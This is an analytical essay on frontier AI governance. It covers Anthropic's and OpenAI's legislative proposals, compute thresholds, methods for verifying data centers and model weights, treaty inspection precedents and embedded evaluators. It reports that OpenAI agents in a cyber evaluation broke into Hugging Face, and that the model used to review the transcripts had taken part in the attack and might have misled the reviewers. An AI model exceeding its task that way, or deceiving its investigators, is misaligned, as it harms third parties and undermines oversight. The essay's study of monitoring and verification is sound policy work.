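In autumn 2026 Anthropic turned its framework into a draft US bill. Politico revealed on 16 October that the company's representatives had been pitching it to lawmakers, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The text soon leaked. Although the bill is domestic, it is unusually direct evidence of the limits a developer chooses when it drafts the rules.

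A developer would have outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, examine its models periodically. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on their findings. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other federal department or official could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

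The judge could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this list leaves out AI-powered fraud. The government couldn't use the bill to take a model off the market if the model might kill only a few people, but the bill would also require testing, public reports and outside evaluation. The article therefore goes too far when it concludes that the government could not regulate such a model.

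Anthropic did not invent the numbers, which appear in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, and in bills before the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly. In California the definition mainly determines which risks a company has to assess and report. Anthropic's draft also uses the numbers to limit when the government can intervene, so intervention would require proof that a disaster of that size is close.

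For the disasters that Anthropic talks about most, the word "imminent" probably matters more than the numerical thresholds. An engineered pandemic could kill far more than 50 people, so Commerce could easily show that the harm was large enough. But if Commerce had tests showing that a model could help someone make the virus, and no evidence that anyone was trying, a judge could reasonably decide that the danger was serious but not imminent.

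The thresholds matter more for smaller incidents. In July 2026, according to METR, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi argues that this case shows the thresholds are too high, since the attack did not cause $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), no incident the leading labs had disclosed by early November had caused damage or deaths on that scale.

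The way harm is added up also affects which developers are exposed. Anthropic borrowed California's numbers, which apply to a single incident. The Future of Life Institute would set the threshold at 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries, either in one event or in total over twelve months across all of a developer's models. If a model contributed to 12 accidents in a year that each killed ten people, the 120 deaths would qualify as catastrophic harm under the institute's rule, but no single accident would reach California's threshold. A company with hundreds of millions of users would much prefer the single-incident rule. However, the institute's rule assigns liability after harm has happened, so it can't directly replace a test for blocking a model beforehand.

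#### Judges and the Commerce Department

In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes the lawyer Nathan Calvin, who thinks the bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Calvin notes that under the bill, Commerce would have to show why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. He adds that the bill also appears to prevent states from suspending a dangerous model.

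The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model before a court rules. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on new findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. The model would usually stay off during these challenges, whereas under Anthropic's draft it would stay on until a judge intervened. Both texts would make Commerce the only federal route for restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which is a disputed feature.

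Anthropic has its own reasons to want a judge involved. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considers the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but he accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit these powers if they distrusted the president. The clause would protect Anthropic from justified orders as well as vindictive ones. Negotiators would face the same problem in deciding whether the head of a treaty agency could stop a training run alone or would need a vote of member states.

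#### Anthropic's defense

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that thezvi reproduces. He said that Anthropic took the thresholds from California law and that companies would remain liable for harm below them, but that it was probably time to reconsider the numbers. He argued that a court's power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He added that a judge could also halt internal use, and that developers would have to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems. If so, developers would have to report an incident like the Hugging Face attack under the bill, even though that attack fell far short of the test for a shutdown.

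Even on Cimino's account, the bill differs from the June framework. The framework lists a court case as only one of several ways to stop a model. Another would let an agency, without having to predict a disaster, forbid a developer's further releases until the developer had fixed a missing or inadequate evaluation. Anthropic also wrote in June that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law at least matched the strongest measures in the framework. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier AI law, argues that the bill fails this test and so shouldn't override any state law. Cimino promised to revise that part. The comparison suggests that when Anthropic had to choose among its own options, it chose one that gave officials less power over developers.

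### OpenAI's testing without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June blueprint for a federal law, avoids the question of how much harm should justify a shutdown by giving nobody the power to order one. CAISI could only recommend safeguards after its tests, and a developer could release a model without penalty if the tests were late. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them.

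The blueprint would put some commercial pressure on developers by requiring federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation. A developer that released a model after a missed deadline might lose government customers for a while. That would matter to a defense contractor but hardly at all to a company that sells chatbot subscriptions.

OpenAI's plan would suit a company that releases models often, because no official could hold one back. It also doesn't specify how much a model must change before CAISI has to test it again. A high threshold would let a company make many small improvements between tests, which again favors a developer with a tested model already on sale. Anthropic's bill is stricter as written because it could stop a model altogether, but it could do so only in circumstances that may never be proved in time.

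Both companies want federal law to replace some state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that OpenAI's most important requirements rely on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. If Congress overrode the state laws at the start, developers could be under neither set of rules until those methods were ready. A treaty could create the same gap if it suspended national limits before its inspectors were ready.

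### Why a fixed number ages

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had got better returns from additional reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another very large pretraining run. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the more capable model. Epoch did not expect the dip to last, but a treaty might have to remain effective through several such changes.

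Gradual progress has a similar effect. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be matched with about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. If states had set the threshold at 10^26 because models trained with that much compute were dangerous, it would soon miss equally dangerous models.

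As chips get cheaper and companies spend more, more companies cross any fixed compute threshold. States would have to decide what the threshold is for. If it marks a level of danger, they should lower it as training becomes more efficient. If it is meant to pick out the few most advanced companies, they should raise it as others catch up. Lowering it favors the leading developer, because its followers stay covered, while raising it favors followers and startups. A company could present either change to negotiators as a routine technical update.

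### Who should be able to change it

Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce official would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The official would have to consider advances in efficiency, which are normally a reason to lower a threshold. If a model used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to match one that used 10^26, Congress would need to pass a new law to cover it. Every change the official could make would release companies from duties, so a review could never extend those duties to the fast follower or the open-weight developer.

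A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let Congress decide which systems are covered. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Elected politicians would be responsible for the definition, but a company that preferred the old one would only have to delay a vote. Anthropic argued when it endorsed SB 53 that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology advances, and in its June framework it asked for a review of who is covered at least once a year. But Bullock found almost no rulemaking power in Anthropic's draft bill.

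The European Commission has more freedom, because it can change the 10^25 figure without a new act of parliament and can designate an individual model below that threshold as a systemic risk. The power to designate individual models lets it cover cases like GPT-5 without covering every other model of the same size. This power also gives companies a reason to lobby over particular models, including their competitors'.

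Under the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, the agency's head could urgently raise or lower the training limit, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council needs ten of its 15 members for a quorum and decides by a majority of those voting, so as few as six states could settle the limit. The United States and China would have permanent seats but no veto. They would probably refuse to join on those terms, since other states could then decide how large a model their companies may train. But if each had a veto, an American or Chinese developer could block a change by persuading only its own government.

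A reasonable compromise would make the threshold easier to lower than to raise. The agency could lower it temporarily when tests showed that smaller models had become dangerous, while raising it would take a vote and published reasons. Companies in the middle of a lawful training run when the threshold dropped could finish it under inspection. The agency would also need to measure training efficiency itself, because developers know best how much it has improved and some would gain by understating it. Each year, a public laboratory could train a model to the same level of ability and record how much compute it needed. The laboratory would use published methods and so need more compute than the best developers, which means states would have to set the threshold somewhat lower than its result implied.

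## Data-center layouts, model weights and claims of confidentiality

States could agree on a compute threshold and how to measure it, and still be unable to tell whether anyone had exceeded it. The companies that own and use data centers have most of the records inspectors would need, but have good reasons not to show all of them to someone who may work for a rival state.

### What an inspector has to find out

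Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks: that the developer did the work it declared, that the agreement allows that work, that the same chips did not also do another large job, and that nobody has a large group of chips hidden elsewhere. A careful cheat will look for the weakest check, so if inspectors would catch a violation nine times in ten under three of them but only one time in five under the fourth, the system will catch that cheat about one time in five.

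| What the inspector needs to know | Records that would show it | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips there are, and of which type | Inventories with serial numbers, purchase records | Data-center operator; chip maker, for its own sales |
| Where they are | Floor plans, positions of the racks | Operator and builder |
| How they connect | Wiring diagrams, settings of network switches | Operator; developer, if it designed the cluster |
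| How hard they are working | Power and cooling readings | Operator; power company, for the site as a whole |
| What they are computing | Workload logs, training code, saved copies of the model | Developer |

A developer that rents its chips may never have seen the data center's floor plan, so states could learn most of what they need about the building from the cloud provider, but only the developer can explain the workload logs in detail. A developer that owns its data centers has nearly everything listed in the table.

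### Counting chips and checking buildings

On a site inspection, officials visit a declared data center and compare a random sample of chips with the inventory. If an operator has secretly moved 1,000 of its 100,000 declared chips, inspectors who ask to see 300 randomly chosen serial numbers have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing. An operator could still move chips between visits, so Scher and Thiergart would add cameras pointed at the chips and gates that both sides monitor.

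Chip custody records track each chip from the factory to its destruction. Scher and Thiergart think keeping these records would work better than searching for secret data centers, because a state could spread a training run over many small sites, and satellite images can't show whether a building contains AI chips. In 2024 fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced chips, so new ones are fairly easy to track. Older chips are harder to track because millions were already in use and no central record of them existed.

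Inspectors could also check data centers the way the IAEA checks nuclear plants, by comparing the plans with the building itself, partly through visits during construction. These design information checks could reveal hidden rooms full of chips at a known site, but not a cluster hidden elsewhere.

Power use offers a cross-check on declared chip counts. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. At that rate, a site with 20,000 should draw about 26 megawatts, and a reading of 39 would suggest 10,000 undeclared H100s. The comparison is much less reliable if the building also houses ordinary servers or a mix of old and new AI chips.

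### Finding out what the chips are doing

Inspectors can't tell from a chip count whether the chips are training a forbidden model, but sensors can help. A power meter records how hard a group of chips is working, and a network tap copies a sample of the data passing between them. Inspectors would then look for readings that don't fit the declared work.

Workload classification uses readings like these to distinguish training from serving customers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would work against a determined state, which could make training look like serving customers if it accepted perhaps 20 percent slower training. They suggest letting an inspector read the code once while recording the power draw, and later check only whether the power draw still matches. This is harder to fool, but the developer has to show the inspector its code at least once.

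Another method limits how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chatbot sends its users only text. An operator could therefore divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to everything else. With the hypothetical chips from the compute example, one group would need about 62 years to perform 10^26 operations. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods if states need something soon. However, the limits could hinder image and video services, and new training methods might need less communication between chips.

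The most thorough method is partial re-running, the spot check on declared work described earlier. It requires the developer to supply the training data, the code, every setting and copies of the model saved during training, which are the same things a thief would want.

### Asking the staff

Large training runs involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's on Gemini. Inspectors could interview them or set up a confidential channel for them to report violations. To recognize a false declaration, staff would also need to see what their employer had declared.

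The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know. If 50 employees know of a secret run and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 64 percent. With ten employees, it is about 18 percent. A government that wanted to cheat would choose a small, loyal team, and AI systems that can do engineers' work would let it make that team even smaller.

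### Which methods are ready

| Method | What companies supply | What could leak | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Entry, inventories, escorts | Layout and security arrangements | Usable now, if states grant access |
| Chip custody records | Serial numbers, owners, sales and moves | Size and location of sites | Register possible within a year; old chips harder to trace |
| Design information checks | Building plans | Weak points in power and cooling | Established for nuclear sites; only a supplement for AI |
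| Sensors | Access to equipment, declarations to compare with the readings | Timing of training; with network taps, parts of models and customer data | One to three years |
| Workload classification | Power and network readings, perhaps one look at the code | Training methods | Easy to fool without access to code |
| Limits on connections between chips | Rewired clusters | Very little | Close to existing technology |
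| Partial re-running | Code, data and saved copies of the model | Nearly everything of value | One to five years, and up to six for a site that both sides trust |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Staff time, protection from retaliation | Whatever employees know | Quick to start; reliability unclear |

The figures in years come from Scher and Thiergart, writing in November 2024, who have low confidence in most of them and assume that governments would make an effort like the American response to the September 11 attacks. They also argue that access can often replace technology. For example, a state that lets inspectors walk in and install cameras doesn't need to wait for a chip that can securely report its own location.

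Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centers compute but could after five years of serious work. They are more hopeful than the other researchers about monitoring equipment outside the chips, which they think companies might design and install in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues point out that precise monitoring could require making millions of devices, one for every chip, and that the best network taps would need changes to hardware built into or around the chips. One sensor per rack would be much quicker to install but would miss more.

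Agreement among these three reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people worked on them. Scher helped write the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage contributed to both that report and the paper by Baker and colleagues. Practical tests would be more convincing, and a few have begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot system for re-running work on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing lets a government-funded team attack its verification equipment and publish the failures. Both firms hope to supply this technology, and Amodo's single rack is far smaller than a data center with 100,000 chips.

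### Why weights are the hardest secret

Stealing a chip leaves a gap in the rack that an inspector can find, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place. Harack and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to demonstrate that nobody has copied a piece of data, so a developer might never learn whether an inspection had allowed someone to copy its main product.

The file is also small. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive that a visitor could carry in a pocket. An ordinary data-center connection of 10 gigabits a second could send it out of the building in about 13 minutes. Searching visitors for devices protects weights better than it protects training methods, because an inspector can memorize an idea but not 500 billion numbers.

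Under an agreement between the United States and China, some inspectors might report to the other side's intelligence service. Scher and Thiergart think that by the time states need such inspections, a leading model's weights and code could be among a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the locations of its nuclear weapons.

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the think tank RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) matched five levels of security to five kinds of attacker. The first level should stop an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. The third should stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee, and the fourth a routine operation by a leading intelligence service. The fifth is meant to stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with perhaps 1,000 specialists and a budget of $1 billion. They thought reaching the fifth level would take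 years of further work and help from national-security agencies.

A rival state's inspectors could have that fifth kind of attacker behind them, and they would already be inside the building. Anthropic's later measures show that commercial security still fell short of stopping such an attacker. In May 2025 the company limited how quickly data could leave the systems that hold its weights. At one megabit a second, for instance, the one-terabyte file would take about three months to copy out, giving guards time to notice. But Anthropic designed these protections against most attackers and excluded states that specifically target the company.

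### Checking without seeing the secret

Managed access lets inspectors see enough to check compliance while shielding unrelated secrets. The host might escort inspectors along an agreed route, cover screens, and let them read a document without taking a copy. Managed access works well for secrets that inspectors don't need to see. Model weights are harder to protect this way because inspectors may have to test the weights, which are themselves secret.

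They would also need equipment that both sides trust. The host would worry that a sensor contained a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors would worry that the host had altered its readings. Baker and colleagues suggest simple devices with a published design, no internet connection and seals that show any tampering. The host could scan all of them and take some apart. If inspectors brought 20 devices and let the host choose five to dismantle, the host would have a one-in-four chance of picking the only one with a hidden transmitter. If all 20 had the same transmitter, the host's engineers would have five chances to spot it.

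All three reports consider a small data center that both sides would secure for partial re-running. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspecting side supplies the chips and makes sure they run computations faithfully, while the host controls everything that leaves the room. The developer brings in its files, the computers run the agreed tests, and only a short result comes out.

The shortest possible result is a single yes or no. At one answer per second, an inspector would need more than 250,000 years to extract the one-terabyte file. But a few answers can reveal a smaller secret. Seven yes-or-no questions can identify one of 128 possibilities, so an inspector free to choose the questions could soon learn how many layers the model has. Fixing the tests in advance prevents this, but a developer that knows the tests can prepare its model to pass them. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing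 how the equipment works while keeping some of the test questions secret and strictly limiting the output.

Cryptographic commitments solve the narrower problem of proving that a file hasn't changed. A computer turns the file into a short code that identifies it but reveals nothing useful about its contents. If a developer gives inspectors the code for its model weights today, it can prove next year that the file it brings to the trusted data center is the same one.

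Some chips can already run a program on data that neither side can see, a feature called confidential computing. Harack and colleagues think this might allow a fairly quick start. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot safety test with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy tools. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a state. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of this and related security features. If the flaws were in the hardware itself, states might have to replace the chips, which Baker and colleagues estimate would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s.

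Developers' engineers would have to help design most of these arrangements, since they know which measurements would give away a training method.

### How nuclear negotiators dealt with trade secrets

The nuclear industry raised similar fears half a century ago. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970 and required states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would pass trade secrets to foreign competitors, and complained that the nuclear-armed states' industries did not have to accept them. The United States and Britain offered to open many of their civilian plants to inspection too.

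A committee of IAEA member states met from June 1970 to March 1971 and wrote a model inspection agreement, INFCIRC/153. It requires the agency to request only the minimum information it needs and to protect commercial secrets. A state can keep its most sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors may read them. It can also reject a proposed inspector and have those it accepts escorted, as long as the escort doesn't delay them.

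The most useful idea was to limit routine inspections to "strategic points", where inspectors could measure nuclear material without studying the whole process. If one step in a plant was commercially sensitive, the state could ask the agency to treat it as a closed box and measure only what went in and came out. Engineers at West Germany's Karlsruhe research center helped develop this approach. Industry's worries strongly influenced the text, but governments brought them to the committee and turned them into general rules for every plant.

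Those limits helped Iraq hide a secret weapons program, which inspectors discovered after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had carried out part of it at a site the IAEA visited regularly. In 1997 the agency's members approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. A host can still use managed access to shield commercial secrets, but it must let the agency obtain credible assurance that nothing undeclared is going on at the site.

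Negotiators have not always found such a compromise. Harack and colleagues note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have had to gather information about civilian biotechnology, possibly including trade secrets. Another reason was that the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously.

Inspectors could use the closed-box method for AI chips, which can be counted as they enter and leave a building. It works less well for model weights, because copying a file causes no physical change that inspectors could measure, whereas removing uranium from a plant reduces the amount inside.

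### Telling real secrets from convenient ones

A company can describe as confidential both a file that would ruin it if stolen and a record that would merely embarrass it. Negotiators could ask anyone who claims confidentiality what exactly would leak, who would receive it, how much harm that would do, and whether a narrower check could avoid the leak. The company will usually know most about the first three questions. Independent engineers should answer the fourth, because a company that dislikes the inspection has little reason to look for a less intrusive one.

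Suppose a treaty lets a developer serve only models that have passed certain tests. The developer would be justified in refusing to give inspectors the weights of the model it is serving, because the weights are the whole product and could leak, perhaps to a rival state. At the rental prices used earlier, whoever stole a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would save about $140 million in computing, plus the cost of the research behind it.

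A narrower check would use trusted equipment to compare the fingerprint of the file in use with that of the tested file and report only whether they match. Inspectors would also have to re-run a few of the model's answers in the trusted data center, because the approved file could sit unused while the chips ran another one. The comparison doesn't require the developer to hand over its weights, so the developer has no good reason to refuse it.

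An operator might refuse to provide its floor plans and wiring diagrams. A rival company might learn something from the network design, but the larger danger is that a foreign military would learn which power line or cooling pump to attack. That fear is reasonable, because the *If Anyone Builds It* draft would itself let states destroy chips as a last resort.

However, inspectors could read the plans on site without taking them away, as nuclear inspectors can, then measure the rooms and trace the cables between groups of chips. The danger justifies keeping the documents in the building but not withholding them from inspectors. An AI cluster on a military base would need stricter limits, which is one reason Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centers away from sensitive military equipment.

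**Declaring chips and hours.** A developer might refuse to tell the agency how many chips it has and how many hours they ran. A competitor that saw the figures could guess when a large training run had begun and prepare for the new model a few months early. This would do the developer some harm, but much less than losing the weights, and most of the harm would end once the model was released. Baker and colleagues regard lists of who owns which chips as less sensitive than records of what the chips compute. They add that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

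The agency would need a developer's exact figures, because inspectors who know only that it has between 50,000 and 150,000 chips can't tell whether it has accounted for enough chip-hours to rule out a forbidden run. The agency could keep those figures from competitors and the public. Technology companies also regularly announce the size of their largest data centers to impress investors. A developer that had done so and then called its chip count too sensitive for an inspector would be invoking confidentiality for its own convenience.

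## Trial inspections at developers' sites

Researchers have tried most methods for checking chips and shielding model weights only on paper or on a few machines. A trial inspection at a working data center would show whether the methods still work when the inventory is out of date or an escort objects to a question. A developer could help negotiators by hosting one, without proposing any text for the agreement.

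### Rehearsals for the chemical weapons treaty

Governments held trial inspections while they negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons and opens ordinary chemical plants to international inspectors. Canada's *Systems study international verification organisation* (1987) found that the staff and equipment an inspectorate would need were hard to estimate without trial inspections of existing facilities.

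Reports from 1990 to early 1992 cover at least ten trial inspections by six countries. West Germany published its *Report on a trial challenge inspection* in March 1990, and East Germany published its *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* that June, before the two countries reunited. Britain held four trials at military sites and the United States held two, according to *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991). Official papers of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, list another by New Zealand, and a later Conference list adds one by Australia. Greco's notes cite several more reports, so the full number was probably higher.

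Governments were preparing for two main kinds of inspection. In a routine inspection, inspectors would check that a declared plant made only what it was supposed to make. A challenge inspection could take them to a site as sensitive as a military base. Cooper (1990), a technical adviser to the British delegation, recalled in *Inspections on Request* that negotiators had first imagined challenge inspections as a dramatic last resort. The British delegation wanted to know whether inspectors could visit even very sensitive sites without learning unrelated secrets.

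Britain's solution was random selective access, in which inspectors see only some of the buildings or rooms and the host can't predict which. Suppose a base has 100 identical bunkers and hides chemical weapons in five of them. Inspectors who open 20 at random have about a 68 percent chance of finding at least one of the five, without seeing inside the other 80. After four trials, Britain concluded that inspectors could do their job without exposing secrets, even at sites where it stored nuclear weapons. Britain was judging its own sites, but the method is simple enough for others to test.

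East Germany proposed that inspectors begin with the least intrusive check and go further only if it left doubts. The United States tried this approach in its two trials.

The final treaty allows a host to limit inspectors to a set number of buildings of their choice during a challenge inspection. The host may also cover sensitive equipment and log off computers. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way. It is hard to say how much of this came from the trials, because managed access was already in the draft by 1991. However, the rule on choosing buildings closely follows the British method.

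The trials could not settle political questions. In late 1991 negotiators still disagreed about whether a state could refuse a challenge inspection, and about who would decide disputes between hosts and inspectors. The treaty eventually gave states no right to refuse. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years in force, so rehearsing the procedure did not make governments willing to use it.

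Industry did not get everything it wanted either. Chemical companies favored a separate agreement for each plant, setting out in advance how to handle that plant's confidential information. Greco considered this too costly, and Sweden proposed dropping it. Separate agreements might be more affordable for AI, because there are far fewer frontier data centers than chemical plants. A European industry association also wanted to limit some additional inspections to the most dangerous class of chemicals, partly to protect company secrets. Most Western governments thought this would make the inspections ineffective.

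Several trial reports stressed that inspectors and hosts could solve confidentiality problems quickly only if they cooperated. This is a reason to be careful with their results, since a state with something to hide may not cooperate the way a host that wants a treaty will. Greco describes no trial in which the host tried to deceive the inspectors.

### What AI developers have let outsiders see

The closest equivalent in AI is probably METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. They read about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, examined the message board the agents had used, and spoke to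 nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and added one of the seven questions. The two sides agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. According to the account by Redwood Research, the nonprofit where Greenblatt works, the team could not run the main model involved in the attack. It also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to ask for each set of data. METR thinks a thorough investigation needs more access, including the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

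On the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a much larger one. They then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each. They estimated from this sample that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Treaty inspectors could check a data center's workload log in the same way, by picking power readings at random and looking for the declared job that caused each one.

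The transcripts were so long that the team relied on AI agents to analyze most of them. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled the team. A rival state's inspectors would be unlikely to accept the host's AI for this work, so they would have to bring one they trusted or read far less.

Wijk and colleagues also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Inspectors with a treaty right to enter would not need an invitation, but their governments might have diplomatic reasons to soften a report.

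### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic as part of his wider plan for slowing AI development. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access", according to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI had already run a small pilot that summer.

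The table's terms for Apollo Research, an AI safety group, come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The other terms come from The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| Arrangement in 2026 | Who went in | Limits on access | Control over publication |
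|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pilot, July to August | One researcher each from METR and Redwood, for three weeks | Escorts; OpenAI's own devices, which stayed on site | Public got a broad summary; OpenAI could redact, and evaluators could not reveal its redactions |
| Anthropic and METR, announced in October | Six METR staff | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute this |
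| OpenAI and Apollo, announced in November | Six people, for four months | No internal Slack; free contact only with approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |

Anthropic's terms are the most generous of the three. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted considerable control over what evaluators published, so METR may have won concessions by holding out. Other evaluators get less generous terms from Anthropic. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

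Even METR's access would not be enough to check a compute limit. If "architecture" includes a model's number of parameters, METR can't estimate training compute by multiplying parameters by training tokens. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic also regards details of its compute and training as too commercially sensitive to publish in full. METR's team could still judge risks without those details, but an inspector would need some of them to check a 10^26 FLOP threshold.

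Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for governments with legal power over the banks, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably choose someone else next time. Amodei now wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, which would make them more like bank examiners. A foreign government's inspectors would still need a separate right to enter.

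No international body can currently force a developer to admit inspectors. Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the organization that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention can't compel an AI company to hand over its model tests. A company can also quietly end a voluntary arrangement. In a comment on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a reader notes that companies taking part in that assessment could have withdrawn without anyone announcing it.

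OpenAI's November program has drawn more criticism. It includes METR, Transluce and Goodfire as well as Apollo, and OpenAI presents it as part of its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi notes, whereas the purpose of a treaty inspection is to check whether a party keeps its commitments.

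### Rivals testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025, according to OpenAI (2025). In 2026 they discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models again. Each would have used the other's commercial models through an API, the connection that business customers use, and neither would have kept the other's data. The agreement would not have covered unreleased models, according to the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*.

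Accounts of the outcome differ. On 22 September, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the talks as still under way. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), published on an investing website, said the deal had fallen through at the contracts stage. The headline of The Information's original report, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, is in the past tense, which fits Ehsan's version better.

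A signed agreement alone would give a treaty inspector very little information. Testing a released model can show that it behaves dangerously, but the inspector can't tell from its answers how much compute was used to train it or what else the developer's chips were doing.

None of these arrangements included an on-site count of chips. As far as public reports show, no government had held a trial inspection at a working AI data center by early December 2026. The closest technical test was Amodo's pilot on a single rack.

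### How a trial could work

Suppose the American and British governments organize a trial at a volunteer's data center with 20,000 of the hypothetical chips from the compute example.

They would first write down the claim to be checked. OpenAI similarly argues that the most useful reports on tests of AI models specify which claim a test was designed to examine. Here the developer declares that the building contains exactly 20,000 AI chips and that, for the past 30 days, those chips ran only the jobs on an attached list. The chips had 14.4 million chip-hours available in that time. An undeclared job that used 5 percent of those chip-hours would have performed about 10^24 operations, the level at which the *If Anyone Builds It* ban begins.

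The inspecting team might have ten members, including chip and network engineers, a power specialist and someone who has inspected nuclear or chemical plants. The two governments would choose them and exclude anyone who had recently worked for the host or a competitor. The host could object to an individual but could not propose a replacement.

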